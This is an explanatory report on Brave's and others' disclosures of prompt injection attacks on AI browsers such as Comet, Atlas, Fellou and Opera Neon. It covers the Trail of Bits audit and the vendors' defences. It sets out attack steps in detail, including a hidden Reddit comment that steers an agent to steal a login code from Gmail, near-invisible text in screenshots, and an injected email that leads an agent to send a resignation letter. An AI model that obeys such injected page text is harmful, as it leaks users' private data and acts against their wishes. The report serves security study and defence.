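# Brave's Disclosures on Perplexity's Comet and the Dispute over AI Browser Safety

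## How text on a web page can take over an AI browser

An AI browser, or agentic browser, is a web browser with an assistant that can read pages, click, type and navigate for the user. Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, released one called Comet in July 2025. In August, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack in which text hidden in a web page took control of Comet's assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its own AI browser, Atlas, in October, and Brave published more attacks the same day. Security researchers and the companies have since argued over whether such browsers should be on the market. The attacks exploit a weakness that researchers described in 2023 and that auditors working for Perplexity found in Comet three months before its release.

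### From a request to a click

An ordinary browser fetches and displays pages, and the user decides what to do with them. *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib's August 2025 report for Brave, gives two examples of what an AI browser adds. A user can ask what a page says about London flights, or tell the browser to book one for next Friday. To book the flight, the assistant has to move between sites, fill in forms and use accounts the user is already logged in to. Comet's more advanced functions therefore need broad permissions. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, users must let Perplexity view their screens, send emails, read their contacts and change their calendars.

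Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, a paper whose authors include Perplexity staff, describe the machinery behind this. The user types into a chat window, a browsing environment loads and operates the pages, and a separate service runs the language model and keeps track of the task. One request sets off a loop:

1. The user asks for something, say a summary of a forum thread. The browser passes the request to the service, sometimes with details of the page that is open.
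2. The model either answers or calls for an action, such as opening an address, reading a page, filling in a form or running a search.
3. The browser carries out the action.
4. The browser sends the result back to the model. Very often the result is the text of a web page.
5. The model picks its next action on the basis of everything it has received so far, and the loop runs again until the model gives a final answer.

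Untrusted text enters at step 4, or at step 1 if the browser sends the open page along with the request. From then on, the model works from the words of whoever wrote the page as well as those of its developer and user. Zhang and colleagues point out that a complicated task can take dozens or even hundreds of actions. Any of these may bring in more untrusted text.

An attacker can plant the text by running a malicious site, breaking into a legitimate one, or posting on a site that lets the public contribute, for example in a product description or a forum comment. The text can also be hidden from the user, either as white letters on a white background or as a comment in the page's code that the browser never displays.

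### One stream of text

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a language model to follow instructions from someone other than its user or developer. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or an image, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the assistant. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. One of their targets was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions hidden from the user on that page affected what the model did. Greshake and colleagues warned that the risk would grow as models gained autonomy, and AI browsers are a fair example of that autonomy.

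The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as one long sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The line is part of the material the recruiter wants judged, but nothing inside the model marks it as material to judge rather than an instruction to follow.

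The comparison in that title is with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example in the name field. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. Developers can label page text as untrusted and train the model to give it less authority, and both measures make an attack less likely to succeed. But neither guarantees safety, because the label is itself more text and training only changes how likely the model is to follow instructions on the page. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

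*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested how much a plain warning to the model helps, using mock business pages. In one scenario, the agent's task was to read one page and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access request as holding up the work, and approving the request would give an outside application access to the user's account. Across this scenario and a second one described below, agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs with such a note and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note instead.

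Hossen then told the model that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, where the addresses and wording made the parties' roles more obvious, the same warning reduced approvals to 1 in 10. These are small samples from a single model, but a developer who had tried only the second version would have concluded that the warning worked.

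A model that never mistook data for instructions might still be unsafe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating the two as an open research problem and adds that hostile data could still corrupt the details of an action. Hossen's second scenario comes close to this. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The agent does that kind of work, but it sets the account's billing notices to go to an address that the attacker put in the guide.

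### Two sites and one assistant

Browsers already have an effective defence against one site reading another's data, called the same-origin policy. Suppose a user is logged in to a bank in one tab and has a recipe site open in another. At login, the bank stored a session cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests so that the bank can recognise the user. The browser may attach the cookie even when the request comes from a different site's page, so without the policy, a script on the recipe site could request the user's account page and read it. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* gives a similar example, in which any malicious site the user visited could read their Gmail messages if the policy didn't exist.

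Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading another site's data. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin by the scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in a web address. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. The recipe site and the bank have different host names, so the browser stops the recipe site's script from reading the bank's page. The policy restricts sending data to another site less than reading data from it, because a ban on sending anything would also ban links.

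Suppose the user asks an AI browser to summarise the recipe page, where an attacker has left a comment telling it to look up the user's bank balance and post it below the recipe. If the model follows the comment, the browser opens the bank's site just as it would if the user had clicked a link. It attaches the cookie, and the bank returns the account page. The browser passes the page's text to the model, which then directs the browser to type the balance into the recipe site's comment box. The same-origin policy doesn't block this because no script from the recipe site has read anything from the bank. People often copy text from one tab to another, and the policy was never meant to prevent that.

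*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak to the agent's interaction history, the running record of what it has seen and done. Whatever the agent reads on one site stays in that record when it moves to the next, where injected text can then act much like a script. The researchers also found that data can leak without an attacker. In every test where a page displayed part of another site in a frame and the user asked BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, to summarize the page in a text box on it, the browser put data from the framed site into the box. No data leaked when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without injected text.

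Attackers have reason to try this because the assistant can use the user's logged-in sessions. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. All seven could give their assistants pages as the logged-in user sees them, though in Atlas's agent mode the user had to turn this on. They argue that when an assistant can also read and act across sites, the same-origin policy, which browsers enforce in code, is only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

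One could try to extend the rule to the assistant. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that had by then audited several such products, proposes that the browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. With one origin on the list, the assistant could send requests only to that origin; with two or more, it could send none. This would stop the recipe site from getting the bank balance, but taken literally, it would also stop the assistant from comparing fares on two airlines' sites. The firm's simpler suggestion is to run the assistant in a separate browser without the user's cookies, though it concedes that this gives up much of the convenience people want from the product.

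### The audit before Comet's release

Perplexity had hired the same firm, Trail of Bits, to test Comet before the launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the work and includes a recording of one attack from April 2025. The auditors first divided the system into two trust zones. The user's machine held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history, since each tool moved data between the zones and an attacker who controlled the tools could control where that data went.

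Four techniques worked on the assistant, often better in combination:

- The page offered directions on how to summarise it, which the assistant tended to follow because the user had asked for a summary.
- The page presented the attacker's instructions as a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors).
- Text on the page imitated the format of instructions from the system's developer.
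- Text on the page imitated a message from the user.

The most awkward problem with a single stream of text, as the two imitations show, is that a label naming a message's author is of little use if anyone can write the label.

Trail of Bits used these techniques to build five working exploits. In each, the user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. Several worked without mentioning Gmail. They directed the assistant to what looked like another part of the same site, but that address redirected the browser to the user's inbox. The assistant, already logged in, collected the text there and submitted it as the page required.

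One exploit depended on spelling mistakes. The auditors had mistyped several words in a fake system warning, and when they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This effect would have been hard to predict from reading the two versions, so a few successful refusals give a developer only limited reassurance.

Trail of Bits ended with five recommendations for companies that build AI into their products. The companies should map trust boundaries before deployment, and keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust. They should also test regularly against a library of injection attacks, give the assistant only the permissions its core function needs, and validate and monitor whatever goes into the model. Keeping the levels of trust separate is difficult for the reason David C describes. The model cannot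 be relied on to respect them, so other software has to enforce them. Restricting permissions helps even when an injection attack succeeds, but it is hard to reconcile with a browser whose purpose is to act in its user's accounts.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said in a statement published with the audit that Trail of Bits' work had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity therefore knew of this class of attack before it released Comet, because its contractor had demonstrated it with working exploits. According to Polley, those exploits no longer worked at launch, but Trail of Bits reports no test of the released browser that would confirm or contradict him. Closing five known routes to the inbox is also easier than removing the weakness they shared. In August, Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet was passing page text to its model without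 distinguishing it from the user's request.

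## Brave's reports on Comet and Perplexity's replies, July to October 2025

Brave found its first flaw in Comet while building a rival product, a version of its browser assistant Leo that could browse and complete purchases for the user. It looked at Comet, which had been out for only a few weeks, and a tool called Nanobrowser for comparison. According to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*, Comet launched at $200 a month, and Perplexity was telling businesses that the security features they needed were "already built into the core of Comet".

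### The August proof of concept

A proof of concept is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, which researchers make without using it on real victims. The one that Chaikin and Sahib published in August starts on Reddit, where anyone can post, so the attacker doesn't need to own a website or break into one. It runs like this:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions for the assistant behind a spoiler tag, which covers the text until a reader clicks on it.
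2. The user opens the thread in Comet and clicks the button that asks for a summary of the page.
3. Comet passes the text of the page to its model, including the covered comment, and the model follows the instructions.
4. The assistant opens the user's account page on Perplexity's site and reads the email address there.
5. It goes to Perplexity's login page, enters that address and requests a one-time password, a short code that Perplexity sends by email.
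6. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
7. It replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code. The attacker can now log in to the user's Perplexity account.

The user's only part in this is to open the thread and click the summary button. After that the assistant needs no further input.

The assistant couldn't request the code from the ordinary login page because the user was already logged in to Perplexity. The instructions therefore sent it to a slightly altered form of the site's address. Browsers match host names strictly, which normally protects users, so the altered address counted as a different host and the existing login didn't carry over. Perplexity treated the visitor as logged out, which allowed the assistant to request the code.

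The demonstration has some practical limits. One-time passwords usually expire quickly, so the attacker would have to be watching the thread, and the user would have to be logged in to Reddit for the reply to appear. A Perplexity account is also of fairly modest value to an attacker. Comet's visit to Gmail is more worrying. Trail of Bits had also got Comet to visit Gmail in its April audit. Many sites send login codes and password resets by email, and an assistant that will fetch one of these for an attacker can probably fetch others.

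### Whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw

Brave followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it. Chaikin and Sahib give these dates, all in 2025:

- **25 July:** Brave discovered the flaw and reported it to Perplexity.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix.
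- **28 July:** Brave tested Comet again, found the fix incomplete and sent Perplexity more details.
- **11 August:** Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish.
- **13 August:** Brave's final test indicated that Perplexity had patched the flaw.
- **20 August:** Brave published its report.

Brave later updated the last entry to say that further testing after publication had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again. The update has no date, but Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, discussed it on 25 August.

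Some of the press coverage got this sequence wrong. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet that risked sensitive user data* dated Brave's first report to 11 August, which would have given Perplexity nine days to respond before publication instead of the actual 26. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* erred in Perplexity's favour by dating a more complete fix to 28 July, the day Brave found that the existing fix didn't fully work.

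Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, said in a statement quoted by SQ Magazine that the vulnerability "is fixed" and that the company had "worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it". Perplexity also said that the flaw had not compromised any user data.

Dwyer and Brave could both be right about the fix. If "this vulnerability" means the particular exploit that Brave sent in July, Brave's own test on 13 August supports Dwyer. The update is about this kind of attack in general. An attacker can reword a comment or hide it elsewhere, and the Trail of Bits audit had already shown that correcting a few spelling mistakes could change whether Comet followed malicious instructions. A patch might easily stop the original comment but miss a modified version. Brave didn't say what it had changed in the later tests, so there is no way to tell how different the successful attack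 was.

Someone deciding whether to use Comet that August, though, needed to know whether it was safe from prompt injection in general, and on that question Brave's later tests count against Perplexity. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, argues that there are infinitely many possible injection attacks and that developers cannot block them as a class. If so, a company can truthfully say it has fixed a particular attack while its browser remains open to similar ones.

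Perplexity's other two statements are harder to fault. According to Brave's timeline, Brave made the discovery alone, so "identify" slightly overstates Perplexity's role, but the two companies did work on the repair together. Brave also presented no evidence of real victims, though outsiders can't easily check Perplexity's claim about user data because the assistant's actions would look much like the user's own to Gmail or Reddit.

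### Brave's four safeguards

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four safeguards that could have prevented the attack. One was for the browser to keep the user's request separate from the page's contents when sending both to the model, and always to treat the page as untrusted. This would have applied when Comet passed the Reddit thread to its model. Willison responded, "If only it were that easy!", since the model would still receive both as a single stream of text. Chaikin and Sahib partly allowed for this by saying that once a model has read untrusted text, the browser should treat the model's output as potentially unsafe.

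They therefore also wanted an independent check that each action matched what the user had asked for. Someone who wants a summary of a Reddit thread has not asked the browser to open their account settings, so a working check would have stopped the assistant before it read the email address. The check gets harder as requests get vaguer. In Hossen's test with the setup guide, changing the address for billing notices could look like one of the pending tasks. The checker would also need protection from the page's text, because an attacker could put instructions for the checker there.

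Chaikin and Sahib also proposed that security-sensitive actions always require the user's approval, such as a prompt right before the assistant sends an email. The same rule, applied to public posts, would have held the reply on Reddit until the user approved it. The assistant would already have read the login code, but the code would not have left the browser, and a user who saw their email address in a draft comment would have had good reason to refuse.

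How well this rule works depends on which software enforces it. Chaikin and Sahib write that "the model" should require the user's involvement, but a model that is already following an attacker's instructions is unreliable at deciding when to ask. Tests that the security firm Guardio published on the same day as Brave's report show that a model can be inconsistent even without hidden instructions. According to Windows Central, Guardio's researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused, in others it stopped at the checkout and asked the user to finish, and in others it completed the purchase with the saved card details. A browser that enforced approval in its own code would have stopped at the checkout every time.

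The last safeguard was to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that a user can't enter the more powerful mode by accident. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. If Comet's summary button had called a model that could only read the page and write an answer, the hidden comment could have spoiled the summary but done little else. This looks like the strongest of the four safeguards against the August attack, because it would work even if the model mistook the comment for the user's instructions. It does much less for a user who has deliberately switched on the agent to handle email or book a flight, which are the tasks AI browsers are supposed to be for.

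### The October disclosures

Brave published its next report on 21 October, the same day OpenAI launched Atlas, as Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* pointed out. By then Comet was no longer limited to a few paying subscribers. Perplexity had announced at the start of the month that it would make the browser free for everyone, according to Perrigo's *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (2025).

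The new attack used a Comet feature that let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in such an image by writing them in faint light blue on a yellow background, where a person would be very unlikely to notice them. The assistant read the instructions and followed them. Willison describes the demonstration in a post of the same title. The user asked who the author of a picture was, and the hidden instructions directed the assistant to find the user's email address on the Perplexity account page, then open a page on another site with the email address added to the end of the web address.

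A filter that searches a web page's text for suspicious instructions would miss these, because they are part of an image and become text only when the assistant interprets it. Their faintness doesn't hinder the assistant much, since software reads colours as numbers and can detect differences that people overlook. If the assistant extracts the words from the image as a separate step, a developer could run a second filter on them. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet extracted the words with text-recognition software, but they couldn't confirm it because Comet's code isn't public. If the model interprets the image directly, there may be no intermediate text to filter.

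A website's owner can see which URLs visitors request, so the assistant could deliver the email address just by opening a page. Brave's proposed approval rule would not have prevented this leak if it required the browser to ask the user only before posting or sending something.

Fellou, another AI browser, had a different weakness. It showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed instructions in a page's visible text. It sent that text to its model as soon as the user asked the assistant to go to the site, so the user didn't have to request a summary or ask a question. In the demonstration Willison describes, instructions on a page led the assistant to open Gmail, read the title of the latest email, and prepare to send it to the attacker's site. Willison thought this was even worse than the Comet attack. The page also included an instruction not to ask the user for confirmation,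 which is a good reason to put any approval rule in the browser's code, where text on a page can't override it.

Little is known about fixes for these two flaws. Brave reported the screenshot attack to Perplexity on 1 October and told the company the next day that it planned to publish. It had told Fellou about the navigation attack on 20 August, two months before publishing. Chaikin and Sahib's timelines list no fix for either flaw, and Willison said it was unclear whether either company had dealt with the problem. The companies may have fixed the flaws without Brave recording it.

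The case of Opera Neon, an AI browser that Opera was then testing with early users, is much better documented. Brave delayed publication at Opera's request and published its report on 31 October. *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how they put instructions in a completely transparent part of a web page. When a user asked for a summary, the assistant opened the user's Opera account page, took the email address and sent it to the attacker's server.

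Brave had reported this on 14 October through Opera's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Three days later the report came back marked "Not Applicable". Opera explains that its system had rejected the report as a placeholder because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack. Staff found the report during a manual check on 20 October and fixed the flaw within eleven hours. Brave tested the fix and confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

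Opera rated the flaw as low-risk, partly because its staff could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time and partly because the user had to visit a particular page and give the right command. A 10% success rate is still a concern, because an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of people with almost no extra effort, and asking for a summary is one of the most ordinary uses of an AI browser. Opera doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on. The rate is still useful, since a video of a successful attack doesn't show how often the attack works.

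Similar flaws kept appearing. In May 2026 Brave reported one in Tabstack, Mozilla's browsing agent. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a page the agent was asked to summarise caused it to submit its conversation history to an attacker's site. Mozilla confirmed the problem within a day, and Brave checked the fix before publishing.

### Other firms' claims and Brave's own interest

On 27 August the security firm LayerX also reported an attack on Comet, which it called CometJacking. LayerX said that clicking a crafted link made Comet treat part of the web address as a request from the user, collect email and calendar data, and send the data out in an encoded form that Perplexity's safeguards missed. Perplexity at first replied that it could find no security impact. It later told Perrigo that LayerX's report was poorly worded, that Perplexity had since found and patched the problem independently,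 and that nobody had exploited it.

In a separate dispute in November, another security firm, SquareX, described an attack on Comet that did not involve prompt injection. It said that an attacker who took over Perplexity's website or one of Comet's built-in extensions could run commands on a user's computer. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity called this "fake security research" and objected that the demonstration relied on a person installing malware by hand. SquareX agreed that its demonstration needed manual steps but said there were other ways to gain access. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that Perplexity confirmed to the publication that it had disabled the feature as a precaution.

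Brave competes with Perplexity for users and was building its own browsing agent. This commercial interest might have influenced which products it chose to test and how alarming it made the results sound, but it has no bearing on whether the demonstrations worked. Perplexity responded to the July report with a fix, and Opera's staff reproduced the attack on Neon.

Brave's plan to offer agentic browsing itself makes its advice harder to follow. Willison made a remark about people in glass houses, and he expected that nobody, Brave included, could build a browser agent safely. In their October report, Chaikin and Sahib called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" until browsers in general became fundamentally safer, but they ended by promising to explain how Brave would bring agentic browsing to more than 100 million users.

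## OpenAI's Atlas and the argument over releasing AI browsers, October to December 2025

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac users worldwide on 21 October 2025. Anyone could use the browser and its sidebar, which answers questions about the open page. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user, was available as a preview to some paying subscribers.

OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from logged-in sites, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Agent mode displayed a similar warning on screen, according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). OpenAI was less consistent about whether users had to supervise the agent. It advised them in the launch post to monitor the agent, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch, "You can watch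 it or you don't have to", as Axios reported in *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

Willison (2025) complained the same day that the main defence seemed to be having the user watch the agent constantly, and he asked for a proper explanation of the other defences. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published one on 22 October. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put significant time and resources into such attacks. He said OpenAI's long-term goal was an agent that people could trust with their browser as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

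### The safeguards in Atlas

Two of the safeguards Stuckey described work without the user's involvement. OpenAI had trained the model by rewarding it for ignoring malicious instructions, which makes it less likely to obey a hostile page but doesn't restrict what it can do if it obeys one. The company had also built systems to detect and block attacks, including a rapid response to new attack campaigns. The second safeguard doesn't protect the first people hit by a new attack, but Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, liked it because OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users and shorten the time each one works.

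Logged-out mode instead limits the damage an attack can do. The agent browses without the user's existing cookies, so if a hidden comment sends it to Gmail, it won't be logged in to the user's account. This protection works even when the attack on the model fully succeeds. But logged-out mode doesn't help with tasks that need an account, and the user has to decide when to choose it. Another commentary on Stuckey's statement, also titled *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), raises the question of whether people will use logged-out mode "when logged in mode is right there". OpenAI may have accepted this concern, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that logged-in access was off by default in agent mode.

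For logged-in mode, Stuckey recommended narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and advised against telling the agent to go through one's email and do whatever was needed. The advice about narrow tasks is sound, but it is unclear which sites should count as trusted. Most people would call Gmail and Reddit trustworthy, yet both are full of text written by strangers, and Brave's August attack on Comet used a Reddit comment.

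OpenAI said watch mode was for sensitive sites such as banks. The agent alerts the user to the nature of the site and pauses if the user moves to another tab. This prevents unattended activity there, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong and stop it. In a quick test by Willison, watch mode didn't seem to start on either GitHub, a site where programmers store code, or an online bank. Atlas carried on even after he switched to another application.

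OpenAI also set some fixed limits. According to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent can't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other applications on the computer. In an earlier version of the help text, which Willison quoted at launch, OpenAI also said the agent couldn't use saved passwords and described ChatGPT as "trained to ask before taking many important actions". That wording seems to let the model decide whether to ask, the same weakness as in Brave's August proposal.

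### Early demonstrations against Atlas

On launch day, a researcher who goes by P1njc70r hid faint grey text in a Google Docs document. When asked for a summary, ChatGPT printed "Trust No AI" instead. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the result. The test showed that Atlas would follow instructions in a page, but not that it would follow harmful ones, which OpenAI's other safeguards might have caught.

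In a second demonstration, the agent was navigating a website and clicked a button that secretly copied a link to the clipboard. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, explains that a user who later pasted without looking could end up on a phishing site, a fake page meant to collect login details. The attack doesn't require the agent to obey hidden instructions, because clicking buttons is part of its normal operation.

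The security firm NeuralTrust found a flaw in Atlas's address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes a string that looks like a link but isn't a valid address. Atlas failed to read it as an address and passed the whole string, including the attacker's instructions, to the agent as if the user had typed a request. LayerX had reported something similar in Comet.

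In NeuralTrust's demonstration, the agent only opened the firm's own website. Jordà suggests that the same trick could make it delete files from a user's Google Drive, but doesn't demonstrate this. Futurism points out that the victim also has to copy the bad link and paste it into the box. NeuralTrust published the flaw on 24 October, the same day it found it, so OpenAI had no time to fix it first. The flaw looks fixable, because the browser can refuse a malformed address or make the user choose between visiting a site and asking ChatGPT, and neither remedy depends on the model's judgement.

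Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told The Register that OpenAI's controls made Atlas harder to exploit, but that carefully written web content could still make it repeat an attacker's text or use its tools to take actions. His assessment fairly describes the first week. Researchers had quickly shown that Atlas was vulnerable to prompt injection, but none of these three demonstrations took private data out of a user's account, unlike Brave's demonstration on Comet.

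### Willison's case for waiting

Willison objected to browser agents as a category, and Stuckey's statement did little to change his view. He wrote that he wouldn't trust any of them until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". His main argument was that 99% is a failing grade in application security. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 versions of an attack would be excellent if the attempts arrived at random, but an attacker can keep trying until one version gets through and then send that version to everyone.

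OpenAI could reply that researchers can't thoroughly test a product they can't install. Trail of Bits did audit Comet before its launch, but Brave and LayerX found more problems once the browser was available. This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but a weaker one for encouraging ordinary users to import their passwords and browsing history, as OpenAI did when users first opened Atlas.

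How long to wait also depends on what the user would miss by waiting. Willison would miss very little, because he had yet to find a use for agent mode, which he compared to watching a first-time computer user learn to use a mouse. Someone with hours of form-filling to hand over might reasonably accept more risk.

A period without a successful attack after release does not show that an AI browser is safe, because an agent that nobody has seriously attacked will have a good record either way. In December Willison quoted a warning from Rehberger that organisations drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

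### Brave's isolated agent

Brave released its own browsing agent in December 2025, in a test version of its browser called Nightly. A forum thread started on 10 December, *AI browsing in Brave now available for early testing* (2025), quotes the announcement, in which Brave repeated its warning about the dangers of agentic browsing and described its safeguards as the minimum needed even for early testing. By 5 May 2026 the agent was in all versions of the browser, but users had to find and turn on an experimental setting. Brave also doubled its usual rewards for people who reported security flaws in the agent, which addresses the argument about testing without turning the agent on for everyone.

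The central safeguard is a separate browser profile, which Brave creates when the user turns the agent on. This profile has its own cookies and site data, and no logins carry over from the ordinary one. The August attack on Comet would have stopped at Gmail's login page if it had been tried against this agent. The user also has to start the agent deliberately. Brave's ordinary assistant can suggest using it but can't start it without consent.

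Keeping the agent in a separate profile offers less protection when the user wants help with email. Srini Devadas of MIT told Nolan that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, and that if attackers trick it, "it is as if you were tricked". A Brave user who wants the agent to deal with email has to log in to the email account inside the agent's profile. A malicious message can then reach an agent that has access to the inbox. The separate profile still protects the user's bank account unless they have logged in to it there too.

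Brave relies mainly on a second model to protect accounts the user does open to the agent. This model checks whether the agent's proposed actions match the user's request. It doesn't receive the raw web page, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. But it does receive the agent's output, and Brave concedes that a page could manipulate the agent into writing text that in turn manipulates the checker.

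Brave also departed from its own advice. In August, Chaikin and Sahib had recommended that security-sensitive actions always require the user's approval. Brave's agent asks for permission only when its model-based checks flag an action as risky. Brave explains that repeated prompts teach people to click through warnings, which is true, but if the checks miss an attack, the user may never get the chance to refuse.

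Google gave the agent in its Chrome browser a similar checker, isolated from untrusted content, and limited which sites the agent can interact with during a task. An agent comparing fares should therefore be unable to open the user's email, even if the user is logged in. This is looser than Brave's separate profile and probably more convenient, but it depends heavily on how well the browser identifies the sites a task needs.

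Sahib has since claimed, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, that OpenAI "implemented several of our security recommendations" in Atlas. Atlas has a distinct agent mode, a way of browsing without the user's logins, and requests for confirmation before some consequential actions, all of which resemble what Brave proposed in August. But the public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI got these ideas from Brave. OpenAI's launch post and help page don't credit Brave, and Willison notes that ChatGPT's earlier agent already offered something like logged-out browsing. OpenAI had published its safety documentation for that agent in July, before Brave's report came out. Sahib may know of private contacts between the companies.

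### OpenAI's case for releasing and patching

OpenAI made its fullest argument on 22 December, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company had built an automated attacker, a language model whose task was to write prompt injections that worked on Atlas's agent. It trained this model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Each attack develops in a loop:

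1. The attacker model writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs Atlas's agent to see how it would behave on reading that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

OpenAI's attacker model has an advantage because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. With only a pass or fail result, the attacker model could learn that an injection hadn't worked, but the reasoning can also show where the agent began treating it as suspicious. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies the company's human testers had missed.

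In OpenAI's example, the attacker model puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent reads the email, treats its instructions as the user's own, and, instead of writing the reply, sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

Limiting which sites the agent could visit wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the task required the mailbox and the attack stayed inside it. A separate profile wouldn't have helped either, once the user had logged in to email there. A confirmation request might have stopped it. OpenAI says in the same post that it designed its agents to ask before sending an email, but it doesn't say whether the agent in the example asked.

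OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users with stronger surrounding safeguards. It published no figures for how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, so readers could not verify the improvement. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aimed to find attacks before outsiders did and make them steadily harder to carry out.

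Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security objected that this kind of testing catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, he argues that the makers are giving authority to a system that lacks strong isolation and a clear permission model. He doubts that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users until there are firmer rules about what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

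I think that objection succeeds against patching alone, but OpenAI also offered logged-out mode, which is a form of isolation. The disagreement is over how much access people should give an agent while the model remains easy to mislead, and OpenAI was willing to leave more of that decision to its users than Brave was.

### Watching the agent, and the comparison with scams

Part of OpenAI's answer is that users can supervise the agent. In Tangermann's examples, the agent took ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart and 16 minutes to find flights for a trip. A user who has to watch all of that might as well do the task themselves. OpenAI would reply that watch mode demands attention only on sensitive sites, so the user can do something else for the rest of the task. This is sensible if the browser recognises the right sites, but attacks often begin on an ordinary page, and some finish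 quickly. In Brave's October demonstration, Comet could leak an email address by opening a web address, and even a user watching closely might not have understood what had happened until it was over.

It is more reasonable to ask people to confirm one important action than to watch the browser for 16 minutes. Confirmation works best when the browser shows exactly what it is about to send and to whom. For example, a user who had asked for an out-of-office reply would surely notice if the browser was about to send a resignation letter instead.

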